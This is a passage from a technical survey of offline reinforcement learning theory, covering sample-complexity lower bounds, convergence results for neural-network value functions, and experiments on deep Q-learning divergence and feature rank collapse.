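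All intermediate states have the same value, because $\alpha\times1=\beta\times(\alpha/\beta)$. The value function therefore contains no information about which states are planted. The problem belongs to one of two families, and within each family any subset of the right size may be the planted one.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
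| $\alpha$, probability of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$, probability of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of action 2 at $\gamma=0.9$ | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Next states in the data from intermediate states (X, Y, Z) | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

The class $F$ has only two functions, one for each family. Actions after the first make no difference, so every policy has the same $Q^\pi$ and even all-policy realizability holds. Half of the data is spread evenly over the intermediate states, and the rest comes from the start state, W, X and Y. The data omit Z, but no policy can reach it, so the concentrability coefficient is at most 16.

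To choose well, the learner must determine whether $\alpha$ is 1/4 or 1/2. The last row of the table shows why the overall frequencies do not help. Rewards do not help either, because the families differ only in the reward of Z. Evidence can come only from intermediate states that appear more than once. For example, two transitions from the same state both lead to X with probability 1/32 in family 1 and 1/16 in family 2. With $S$ states, such repeats are rare until the dataset has about $\sqrt S$ transitions. The theorem gives a somewhat weaker bound. With fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ transitions, every algorithm loses at least a constant fraction of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on some problem in the two families. With $10^{30}$ possible states, which is few for camera images, the proof still covers datasets of 500 million transitions.

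Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the data contained only planted intermediate states, the share of transitions to X would equal $\alpha$, and a few dozen transitions would usually settle the question. Adding data from states that no policy reaches makes the problem unsolvable, because the learner cannot tell which transitions to discard. Extra inputs do not cause this problem in one-step regression with a realizable class. A learner that could act in the environment would also need to try action 2 only a few dozen times.

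The conditions that make other problems solvable all fail here. In family 2 at $\gamma=0.9$, the Bellman update of family 1's function is 4.5 at planted states and 1.5 at unplanted ones. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible planted subset, so the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to $S$. A list of candidate models would be just as long. BVFT's stronger coverage condition fails because unplanted states lead to Z, which is missing from the data.

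A dataset collected by running a policy cannot include unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues also prove a version for data from a mixture of policies. They replace Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states, and repeat this many times. Unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next, so every state is reachable. However, the probability that a policy reaches the final, informative reward halves with each layer, so the data can satisfy concentrability while almost never including that reward. The required number of samples is either close to $S^{1/3}$ or exponential in $C$ or in the horizon.

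### Whether whole trajectories help

These lower bounds assume that the learner sees separate transitions. A learner that saw whole trajectories could solve the simpler construction, because each trajectory that begins with action 2 shows whether X or Y follows. Foster and colleagues left open whether trajectories help in general.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that realizability and a small concentrability coefficient are not enough for sample-efficient policy evaluation. Their argument first considers data made up of separate transitions. If every function in $F$ gives two states the same values, and the learner sees each state at most once, it has no basis for telling them apart and can do no better than pool them, as BVFT does. In the pooled process, the evaluated policy moves between groups of states with the average transition probabilities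 in the data. They prove that the number of samples needed in the worst case grows with the concentrability coefficient of this pooled process, which can be exponentially larger than that of the original process.

The example has $H$ levels, each with three hidden conditions. The learner sees only states, and each condition has an enormous number of them. The evaluated policy moves from condition 1 to condition 2, then to condition 3, where it stays. The policy that collected the data nearly always takes a different action. When the process is in condition 1 or 2, that action keeps it there half the time and otherwise moves it to condition 3. Since the evaluated policy is in condition 3 from the third level on, the data cover it well, with a coefficient of order $H^3$.

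Pooling conditions 1 and 2 changes this. Condition 1 is much more common in the data, and the evaluated policy's next step from condition 1 stays within the group. In the pooled process, the policy therefore remains in the group with probability at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ at each step. With 20 levels, it is still in the group at the end with probability at least 2.7 per cent, but only about one in a million episodes in the data reaches that point. A learner that has to rely on the pooled process needs to know the rewards at that point, which it almost never sees.

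A trajectory would show that two consecutive steps of the evaluated policy always lead out of the group. Jia and colleagues hide this by giving every level $K$ copies. Between copies, the evaluated policy's action leaves the state unchanged, and the other action replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that level. The data policy chooses between the two actions at random. With $K=21$, all but one in a million passes through a level include a fresh draw, after which the state no longer depends on earlier levels. The evaluated policy never takes the action that causes a fresh draw, so its value stays the same. Whole trajectories then carry almost no more information than separate transitions, and the number of trajectories required is exponential in $H$, even with two actions and two candidate functions.

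Trajectories do help if the class is linear and contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy. Under concentrability, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* proves that about $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithms, are enough to evaluate a policy to accuracy $\varepsilon$ if the learner knows the policy that collected the data. For control, about $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ are enough even if the learner doesn't know that policy, which improves a 2024 result by a factor of $Cd$.

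The method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the episode, while another earns 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next state. Both are worth 1 under every policy, so they can have identical features. No linear function of those features can then represent the different immediate rewards, and completeness fails. The learner avoids this problem by extending the regression target along the trajectory, adding up the observed rewards until it reaches a state where the choice of action can change the value by more than a threshold $u$. The extended updates belong to a linear class with larger coefficients, and skipping changes the value of any policy by at most $Hu$. Separate transitions cannot supply these targets because they do not show several consecutive steps.

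The learner does not know in advance which states to skip, so it searches over rules with about $Hd^2$ parameters in total. According to the paper, no computationally efficient way to do this for control is known.

The positive and negative results differ in what $F$ contains. In the simpler construction of Foster and colleagues, actions at intermediate states make no difference under any policy, so the learner could skip all those states and link action 2 directly to X or Y. In the problems of Jia and colleagues, $F$ represents only the evaluated policy's values. The learner cannot tell from those values whether a different action would matter, so following the data policy through a state could change the quantity the learner wants to estimate.

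The positive result also covers finite classes that contain every policy's value function, because such a class fits inside a linear class with one feature per function, but the number of trajectories then grows polynomially in $|F|$ rather than logarithmically. *Trajectory Data Suffices* credits Foster and colleagues with a negative result for general classes of this kind, but the theorems Foster and colleagues prove are about data made up of separate transitions.

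### Knowing $Q^*$ almost exactly and still choosing badly

Completeness makes control possible when the data cover every policy. Real datasets rarely do, so it is more realistic to assume only that they cover the optimal policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that realizability of $Q^*$ and completeness are not enough under this weaker assumption.

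The construction has two actions in the start state. One pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$, and the learner does not know which is which. The better-paid action leads to a random member of a large group of middle states, all of which lead to an "easy" final state. The other action leads to a second large group, whose members all lead to a "hard" final state. The final states offer three actions, x, y and z:

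| | z | x and y, in an unknown order |
|---|---|---|
| Easy final state | 1 | 0 and −2 |
| Hard final state | 0 | 1 and −2 |

Both final states have an optimal value of 1. Every middle state therefore has an optimal value of 1 too, and the start actions have values $1.5$ and $1.5+\Delta$. The class needs four functions to cover all the possibilities, one for each combination of the order of the start actions and the order of x and y. It is complete because every function in it gives both final states an optimal value of 1. The data contain both start actions equally often and only z in the final states, so they cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of 2.

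The learner never sees x or y, so trying one of them in the hard final state earns −0.5 on average. Its only safe plan is to reach the easy final state and take z. Comparing the rewards of the start actions shows the way there, but this takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. Alternatively, the learner can look for a middle state that appears both after a start action and before a final state, which takes about $\sqrt S$ samples. Until one of these succeeds, a guess earns $1+\Delta/2$ on average instead of $1.5+\Delta$. The full theorem states that a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of

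$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

samples. With whole trajectories a similar bound holds, with $2^H$ as a third term in the minimum and a polynomial factor of $H$ in the denominator.

The four functions differ by at most $\Delta$ along the optimal policy's path, so any of them approximates $Q^*$ there to within $\Delta$. In most problems, the loss in value from confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ is about $\Delta$. Here it is about $1/2$, because the optimal value of the worse start action assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, and the data do not identify that behaviour. If the data also covered x and y, one observation of each in a final state would be enough.

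This is consistent with Golowich and Moitra's guarantee for complete linear classes with partial coverage, because the linear class spanned by the four functions is incomplete. Adding the two candidate functions for the final states gives a function whose best value is 2 in the easy state and 0 in the hard one. Its update separates the two groups of middle states, which no linear combination of the four functions does.

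Several value functions may remain plausible, so the paper proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the problems those functions allow, with a discount for problems whose optimal policy the data cover poorly. Suppose a single state has three actions, and the two remaining candidates assign them the values $(1,0,0.99)$ and $(0,1,0.99)$. Acting greedily on either candidate earns nothing if the other is correct, while the third action loses only 0.01 in both cases. Chen and Jiang's algorithm for problems with a known gap between the best and second-best actions picks the candidate with the lowest predicted return, but here the two candidates tie and both lead to a risky action. The new rule's guarantee depends on the true gap, but using the rule does not require knowing that gap, so it does not need Chen and Jiang's additional online interaction.

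### Enough samples but too much computation

A problem can be solvable from few samples but still take too long to solve computationally. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study linear classes that contain $Q^\pi$ for a specified set of policies. The learner may query a simulator at any state-action pair and must find a policy nearly as good as the best one in the set.

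Efficient algorithms exist when the set contains all policies. Karimi and Tan instead consider the policies that are greedy for some linear function of a second set of features. They prove that getting within 0.05 of the best such policy is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from an approximate version of MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of features.

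In the table below, "yes" means that some algorithm needs only a number of samples polynomial in the horizon, the coverage coefficient, the inverse accuracy and either $d$ or $\ln|F|$. The last row is about computing time.

| The class contains | Data | Task | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^\pi$ for every policy (linear class) | Transitions with well-spread features | Evaluation and control | No: about $(d/2)^H$ samples |
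| $Q^\pi$ for every policy | Transitions that cover every policy | Evaluation and control | No: at least order $S^{1/3}$ samples |
| $Q^\pi$ for the evaluated policy | Trajectories that cover that policy | Evaluation | No: exponential in $H$ |
| $Q^\pi$ for every policy (linear class) | Trajectories that cover every policy | Evaluation and control | Yes, but evaluation requires a known data policy |
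| $Q^*$ and the update of every member | Transitions that cover every policy | Control | Yes |
| $Q^*$ and the update of every member | Transitions that cover the optimal policy | Control | No: order $\sqrt S$ or $1/\Delta^2$ samples, whichever is smaller |
| $Q^*$ | Transitions that cover every state to which any action can lead | Control | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$ for a set of greedy policies (linear class) | Simulator | Control within the set | Not in polynomial time, unless P = NP |

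## Convergence proofs for neural networks and their assumptions

The lower bounds in the previous section hold for every algorithm, including those that train neural networks, so a convergence proof for a network has to assume more than realizability. It also has to replace the steps in the linear proofs that rely on a convex function class, exact regression solutions and fixed features. A network class is usually not convex, gradient descent may not reach the best fit, and the hidden layers' features change during training.

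### One neuron with two solutions

When the set of functions a network can represent is not convex, a small change in the target can cause a large change in the best fit. This can happen even with a single neuron. Suppose two states have inputs 1 and −1, and the network is $f(x)=b\max(0,wx)$. The neuron is active at no more than one of the two inputs, so the network can represent the values $(c,0)$ and $(0,c)$ but no pair with two non-zero entries. With equal data from both states, the target $(1,1)$ has two best fits, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The targets $(1.01,1)$ and $(1,1.01)$ are close together, but their best fits, $(1.01,0)$ and $(0,1.01)$, are about a hundred times further apart.

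This can trap fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) even when the data match the policy. Suppose each of two states leads to either state with equal probability, with rewards 5.5 and −4.5 and $\gamma=0.9$. The true values are 10 and 0, which the network can represent exactly. FQE converges to them when it starts from zero. When it starts from $(0,-5)$, the first target is $(3.25,-6.75)$, the best fit is $(0,-6.75)$, and the estimates converge to $(0,-8.18)$.

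Adding a second neuron solves the problem, because two neurons can represent any pair of values, so the class becomes complete. With continuous states, no fixed width makes the class complete, and a wider network can be further from completeness than a narrower one.

### Divergence on the policy's own data

With a nonlinear class, TD learning can diverge on data from the policy's own stationary distribution. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this in their 1997 paper, with three states and one parameter. From state $i$ the process stays or moves to state $i-1$ (from state 1 to state 3), each with probability one half, so it visits all states equally often. All rewards are zero. In a version of their class with simple numbers, the value of state $i$ is

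$$V_i(\theta)=e^{\theta/10}\cos\!\Big(\theta-\frac{2\pi i}{3}\Big).$$

As $\theta$ increases, the vector of three values spirals outwards around zero, growing by a factor of 1.87 with each turn. As $\theta$ decreases, it spirals inwards, so the class can approximate the true values arbitrarily closely, although no $\theta$ gives them exactly.

At $\gamma=0.9$, the Bellman update shrinks the vector to 0.45 times its length and turns it 60 degrees in the direction of increasing $\theta$. TD can move the estimate only along the spiral, and moving forwards brings it closer to this target. But the target turns with the estimate and stays 60 degrees ahead. The expected update of $\theta$ is proportional to $0.156\,e^{\theta/5}$, which is always positive, so the estimates diverge from every starting point.

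Repeated full fits would converge to zero here, because the best fit anywhere on the spiral lies on an inner turn, where the values are about a third as large as before. TD diverges because a small gradient step cannot jump between turns.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, identify the term that breaks the linear argument. The matrix that describes how the expected TD update changes with the parameters contains

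$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[(T^\pi f-f)\,\nabla^2 f\big],$$

where $\nabla^2f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the parameters. For a linear class, $\nabla^2f$ is zero. For a network, this term can outweigh the part of the matrix that on-policy data make stable. It also vanishes at an exact solution, because the Bellman error there is zero, which is why some proofs can guarantee convergence from a nearby start.

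### How large a network needs to be to represent $Q^*$

Approximating a general function to a given accuracy can take a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the dimension $d$ of the state. Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, give conditions under which $Q^*$ avoids this. They consider finitely many actions and write the next state as a function of the current state, the action and random noise. Their main conditions are that:

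- networks whose size is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ approximate the reward and transition functions to within $\varepsilon$, up to a factor polynomial in $d$;
- rewards are bounded and change at a limited rate with the state;
- under the same action and noise, the distance between two states grows by at most a factor $\eta<1/\gamma$ per step.

Then for any distribution over states, some network of polynomial size has a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$. The network uses the ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, or a leaky variant of it.

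The last condition keeps $Q^*$ from becoming too steep. If rewards change by at most $c$ per unit of distance, $Q^*$ changes by at most

$$c\,(1+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta^2+\dots)=\frac{c}{1-\gamma\eta}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $10c$ for $\eta=1$ and $100c$ for $\eta=1.1$. Chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly, can violate the condition. At $\gamma=0.99$ it allows growth of only about 1 per cent per step.

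Random transitions can also make the problem smoother. Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, studies continuous-time control in which noise pushes the state in every direction. The maximum over actions can put kinks in the value of the next state, but averaging over the noise removes them. For well-behaved rewards and dynamics, the Bellman update of any bounded function has continuous second derivatives in the state. Its rate of change in the action is bounded, but it may still have kinks there.

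This smoothing weakens as the time step shrinks. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a one-dimensional state, the kink in $|x|$ becomes a curve whose second derivative is at most 8. With a time step a hundred times shorter, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the second derivative reaches 80, so a network needs more parameters to approximate the update.

Jentzen and colleagues establish approximate realizability, while Qi's result is closer to approximate completeness because it covers the updates of all bounded functions. Neither result shows that training finds the right network. Jentzen and colleagues construct their network from networks that already approximate the rewards and transitions, and Qi states that the result is not a convergence theorem for Q-learning from samples.

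### Fitted Q-iteration when updates stay smooth

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) gives the most direct extension of the standard FQI theorem to neural networks. It fits ReLU networks in which most weights are zero, and defines a second class $G$ of functions built by composing smooth functions of a few inputs each. The main assumption is that $G$ contains $T^*f$ for every network $f$ in the first class. Since suitable networks approximate every member of $G$, this assumption is an approximate form of two-class completeness.

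The assumption holds if the rewards and the density of the next state vary smoothly with the current state, as in the smooth problems described earlier. It can also hold for deterministic transitions, but the update may then be as steep as the network that produced the target.

Let $\phi$ be a coverage coefficient that allows for every sequence of policies, and let each round use $n$ fresh, independent transitions. If the hardest component of the functions in $G$ has $q$ inputs and smoothness $p$ (roughly, $p$ bounded derivatives), the average loss of the greedy policy after $K$ rounds is at most of order

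$$\frac{\phi\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,n^{-p/(2p+q)}+\frac{\gamma^{K+1}r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. The network has to grow with the dataset. With $p=2$ and $q=4$, it needs about $\sqrt n$ non-zero weights.

The theorem assumes that every regression reaches its global minimum, so it leaves out the difficulty of training. It also replaces DQN's replay buffer with independent samples. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) removes the independence assumption for data that come from a fixed policy and whose dependence fades exponentially over time. It also allows fully connected networks. Its rate is $n^{-p/(2p+2q)}$, where $q$ can be the dimension of the set on which the inputs lie, even if the state has many more coordinates. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the bound when $p=2$.

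| Effective inputs $q$ | Independent data | Dependent data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 4,096 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times | 4.2 million times |

Halgryn and colleagues still assume completeness, broad coverage and an exact minimiser in each round. They also require the noise in the targets to be independent of the state-action pair, which rules out problems where some transitions are random and others deterministic. The result covers sampling schemes that keep transitions in order and never repeat one within a batch, so it does not cover DQN's usual scheme, which draws uniformly with replacement.

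### Networks wide enough to be almost linear

Another group of proofs deals with training itself by making the network so wide that its features barely move. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, study TD learning with

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,w_j^\top x),$$

where $x$ encodes the state-action pair. The signs $b_j$ stay at their random initial values, and only the vectors $w_j$ change. After each step, the algorithm projects the weights back to within a distance $B$ of their starting point. A typical $w_j$ can therefore move by only about $B/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 for $B=10$ and a million neurons.

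A neuron's contribution is linear in $w_j$ as long as $w_j^\top x$ keeps its sign. If the data do not concentrate near the boundaries where signs change, few neurons switch on or off during training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features come from the initial weights. The functions it can represent form a convex class, so the stationary-distribution argument for linear TD applies again.

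With on-policy data, Cai and colleagues bound the expected squared difference between the network's average-weight estimate after $T$ steps and the fixed point of the linear model by a term of order

$$\frac{B^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}+\frac{B^3}{m^{1/2}}+\frac{B^{5/2}}{m^{1/4}}.$$

As with linear TD, the fixed point is $Q^\pi$ if the linear class contains it, and the proof does not need completeness. However, realizability here means that $Q^\pi$ is in the linear class around the initial weights, which is smaller than the class of all networks of that size. A larger $B$ enlarges the linear class, but the network then needs more neurons to stay nearly linear. Doubling $B$ requires 1,024 times as many neurons to keep the last term unchanged.

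For Q-learning, Cai and colleagues need a much stronger condition. For any two functions $f$ and $g$ in the linear class and some $\nu>0$, the data must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-g)^2\big]\ge(\gamma+\nu)^2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(\max_a f-\max_a g)^2\big].$$

This condition directly makes the projected Bellman operator a contraction. But suppose the data contain four actions equally often, and two functions differ only at the best action in each state, by a constant amount. The left side is then a quarter of the squared difference, so the condition requires $\gamma<1/2$. A richer class is more likely to contain such a pair, so the extra width that helps with realizability can make this condition fail.

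According to *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), Xu and Gu proved in 2020 that deep Q-learning with a sufficiently wide network converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The paper also describes a 2024 analysis by Che and colleagues of TD learning with overparameterised linear networks, but that analysis does not extend to deep networks.

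When a linear model has at least as many features as the data has distinct state-action pairs, and the feature vectors of those pairs are linearly independent, a full fit matches the average target at every pair. If every next pair also appears in the data, FQE then reproduces exact value iteration for the observed transitions and converges. If some next pairs are missing, their values depend on how the model generalises, and FQE can diverge even with no regression error. In the two-state counterexample with data from state 1 alone, each fit is perfect but multiplies the estimate by $2\gamma$, so FQE diverges for $\gamma>1/2$.

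### Starting close to a realizable solution

*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that some weights $W^*$ represent $Q^*$ exactly and that training starts near them. It does not require extreme width or assume that training finds a global minimum. The permitted starting distance from $W^*$ is proportional to $\rho\,\|W^*\|/K$, where $K$ is the number of neurons per layer and $\rho$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in the weights near $W^*$. Within this distance, the regression loss is close to a convex function.

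Their algorithm collects data with an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, draws independent batches from a buffer of $N$ transitions and lowers $\varepsilon$ as the estimate improves. The theorem states that each outer round multiplies the distance to $W^*$ by at most

$$\gamma+c\,(1-\gamma),\qquad 0<c\le(1-\gamma)^2,$$

until the error reaches the order of $1/\sqrt N$. A larger $c$ means more exploration and a larger permitted starting region, but slower convergence. The $\varepsilon$ schedule depends on the unknown distance to $W^*$, which Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing with bounds from the theorem.

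The theorem assumes neither completeness nor near-linearity across the whole class, but its listed assumptions are not sufficient for the stated rate. A single ReLU neuron with a positive weight reproduces the earlier one-state control problem with features 1 and 2, including its exact solution. At $\gamma=0.9$ the theorem's factor is at most 0.901, but if the learner acts at random half the time, a full fit near the solution multiplies the error by 0.97, even with unlimited data. With purely random actions, the solution is unstable, as before. The result therefore needs a further condition that limits how far exploration shifts the data away from the greedy policy.

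### Target networks with nonlinear classes

Fellows and colleagues analyse policy evaluation with a target network that stays fixed for $k$ gradient steps. Let $H$ describe how the regression gradient changes with the trained parameters, and $J$ how it changes with the target parameters. For a linear class these are $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$, and the behaviour of FQE depends on $H^{-1}J$. For a network both matrices vary with the parameters, so Fellows and colleagues average them along the line from the current parameters to a fixed point.

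The proof assumes that, in a region around the fixed point, the norm of $H^{-1}J$ stays below 1 and the regression loss curves upwards in every direction. If the iterates stay in this region, the expected parameter error shrinks geometrically to a level determined by the gradient noise, for a small enough fixed step size $\alpha$ and a large enough $k$. The error can shrink this way even where the TD update does not contract.

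For example, suppose a full fit shrinks errors to at most 0.85 times their size, one TD step can enlarge them by a factor of 1.5, and $\alpha=0.1$. The theorem then guarantees a contraction for $k\ge28$ if the smallest curvature of the loss is 1, and for $k\ge275$ if it is 0.1. A target network gives no such benefit when step sizes shrink to zero, because the parameters hardly move between target updates and the method behaves like TD.

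The theorem assumes near-linearity around a solution and a contracting full fit, instead of completeness or realizability. But the solution need not be $Q^\pi$. In the example of the neuron with two solutions, each solution attracts nearby estimates, so the estimates can converge to one that is not $Q^\pi$.

Fellows and colleagues also propose a regulariser that is zero whenever the trained and target parameters agree, and argue that it can always make full fits contract without changing the fixed points. This works only if the regularised loss still curves upwards. The regulariser leaves $H-J$ unchanged, and this difference is −0.2 in the two-state counterexample at $\gamma=0.9$. If the regularised curvature is $D>0$, a full fit multiplies the error by $1+0.2/D$, which is always greater than 1. Such a regulariser therefore cannot fix a problem in which every step moves the parameter the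 wrong way.

### Learning state values from executed actions

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) covers a different kind of algorithm, used in robot navigation. The algorithm trains a network to predict the value of a state and chooses actions by combining this network with a model of what each action leads to. The regression targets come from the actions the learner took, so their mean is an average over its behaviour, whereas the Bellman optimality update requires the best action. If the best of two actions is worth 10, the other is worth 6, and the learner takes the best action except for the tenth of the time when it chooses at random, the mean target is 9.8 instead of 10, however much data it collects.

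The framework splits the error of each update into six parts, which come from fitting the network, reusing transitions, constructing the targets, sampling from the replay buffer, selecting actions and exploring. Under a coverage condition, a weighted sum of these parts bounds the expected loss of the final policy. Each problem has $H$ steps, and the state includes the number of steps remaining. An error can therefore affect only states with more steps remaining, and only the last $H-1$ updates contribute to the bound.

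Kolomeytsev proves that the expected loss goes to zero for a version of the algorithm that draws fresh transitions from a simulator, solves each regression almost exactly and computes each action's value without error. The neural-network rate also relies on Bellman closure, the counterpart of completeness for this algorithm, which Kolomeytsev verifies for one family of problems with continuous states. For the version with a replay buffer and stochastic gradient descent, Kolomeytsev specifies how quickly the six errors must shrink but does not prove that they shrink that quickly during training.

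## Experiments with neural value functions

The theorems for neural networks leave out much of what practitioners do, so experiments are needed to show how ordinary training behaves. Experiments have found three kinds of failure: value estimates can grow without bound, rise far above any possible return but stay finite, or converge to a wrong function.

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, by van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), is the largest early test of divergence. The "deadly triad" is Sutton and Barto's name for combining function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping (computing targets from current estimates). Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 Atari games, for about 20 million frames per run. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no true value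 could exceed 100 in magnitude, so they called any larger estimate soft divergence.

None of the runs produced unbounded estimates, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61 per cent of runs with the plain Q-learning target, where estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100. It was much rarer with target networks or with double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. The table shows how the rate changed with other settings.

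| Change in training | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 steps of observed reward in the target | 94% to 21% | also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% | about 10% throughout |
| From uniform replay to heavy sampling of transitions with large errors | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Soft divergence usually went with poor scores. Some agents with value estimates near 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks also scored better, although they produced impossible estimates more often. Since nobody knows the true values for Atari, the experiments don't show how much of the excess came from incompleteness and how much from taking the maximum over noisy estimates.

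van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the rise and recovery in the two-state counterexample by replacing the values $\theta$ and $2\theta$ with $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$ and letting TD learning adjust both $w$ and $u$. With $\gamma=0.9$, equal data from the two states and $u=0$ at the start, the expected update raises $u$ towards 3. $w$ grows until $u$ passes about 2.35, then shrinks to zero. Increasing $u$ brings the ratio of the two features closer to 1, which stabilises the update of $w$. The second parameter also lets the class approximate any pair of values, but that alone does not explain the recovery, because TD diverged earlier with two linear features that could represent every pair exactly.

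### Small problems with known values

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) ran FQI with two-layer networks on eight problems small enough for them to compute $Q^*$, including gridworlds and a discretised pendulum. They first used exact updates at every state-action pair, then sampled transitions, and finally a replay buffer. Only 0.9 per cent of the experiments diverged, meaning that the largest estimate grew to more than ten times the largest value of $Q^*$.

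Convergence to a wrong function was much more common. With exact updates, small networks ended much further from $Q^*$ than the best approximation to $Q^*$ in the same class. The gap was much smaller for large networks. Coverage and sampling error cannot explain the gap, because the data included every state-action pair and the targets were exact. A failure of realizability alone cannot explain it either, because the comparison already accounts for the distance from $Q^*$ to the class. The remaining explanations are that the network has to fit every intermediate update, as completeness requires, and that gradient descent may miss the best fit.

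Fu and colleagues used the same setting to test whether moving targets cause instability. They replaced the update $Tf$ with $(1-\alpha)f+\alpha Tf$, which slows the targets but weakens the contraction, raising its factor from $\gamma$ to $1-\alpha+\alpha\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the factor is 0.99, so halving the error takes 69 rounds instead of 7. In most cases the full update was fastest and gave the best final result. Slower targets helped slightly with the two smallest networks.

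Sampling error mattered more. Returns rose with the number of samples, and too many gradient steps per sample lowered them. Stopping each fit at the best moment helped modestly, but doing so requires knowing the true error or return. Large networks still did best, because a small function class did more harm than overfitting.

The best data distribution depended on whether there was sampling error. With exact updates, broad distributions over state-action pairs did better than narrower ones, including the current policy's distribution. With sampled data, a replay buffer and 64 units per layer, uniform sampling reached a normalised return of 0.25, compared with 0.39 for the current policy's distribution and 0.49 for prioritised replay. When samples were few, which pairs the learner sampled therefore mattered as well as breadth of coverage.

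### Features that lose rank during training

A network may be large enough to represent $Q^*$ and still become unable to fit it during training. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the effective rank of the last hidden layer's feature matrix. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99 per cent of the sum of all of them. For example, a matrix with singular values 90, 9 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.

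On fixed Atari datasets, the effective rank of 512-dimensional features often fell to between 20 and 100, and performance usually fell with it. Several controls pointed to bootstrapping as the cause:

- A dataset four times as large, with broader coverage, did not prevent the collapse.
- Restarting the network from new random weights in every round did not prevent it either.
- It also occurred in FQE, so the maximum over actions was not the cause.
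- It did not occur when the network fitted observed returns, or $Q^*$ itself.

In a gridworld, Kumar and colleagues also fitted $Q^*$ with a linear function of the current features, and the error rose as the rank fell. The full class of networks had not changed, but with those features, no choice of last-layer weights could still approximate $Q^*$ well. Realizability of the full class does not prevent this, because it does not determine which features gradient descent learns.

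They then added a penalty on the squared largest singular value minus the squared smallest. On small offline Atari datasets, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent. It also improved CQL, an offline method that keeps estimates low for actions missing from the data, in 11 of the 16. When the learner collected its own data, the penalty raised the median performance of Rainbow, a DQN variant that combines several improvements, by 20.6 per cent but lowered that of DQN by 11.5 per cent. The paper proves that rank tends to fall in two simplified models, kernel regression and deep linear networks, but it does not prove that the penalty leads to accurate values.

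### Good features and the wrong mixture of data

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) removed feature learning from the problem in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. For six standard control tasks, they trained a value network and a policy online, froze the network's last hidden layer, and used its outputs as linear features to evaluate the final policy. They started with a million transitions from that policy, which gave accurate evaluations, and then added data from other policies.

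The next table shows the root-mean-square error of LSTD as they added transitions from random behaviour.

| Random transitions added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 13.88 |
| 0.5 million | 9.38 | 32.73 |
| 1 million | 13.18 | 45.61 |
| 2 million | 16.86 | 67.78 |
| Average true value | 321 | 337 |

Lack of coverage cannot explain the increase. Even in the worst case, a third of the transitions came from the evaluated policy, so the density ratio was about 3. The added data changed only the weights of the regression.

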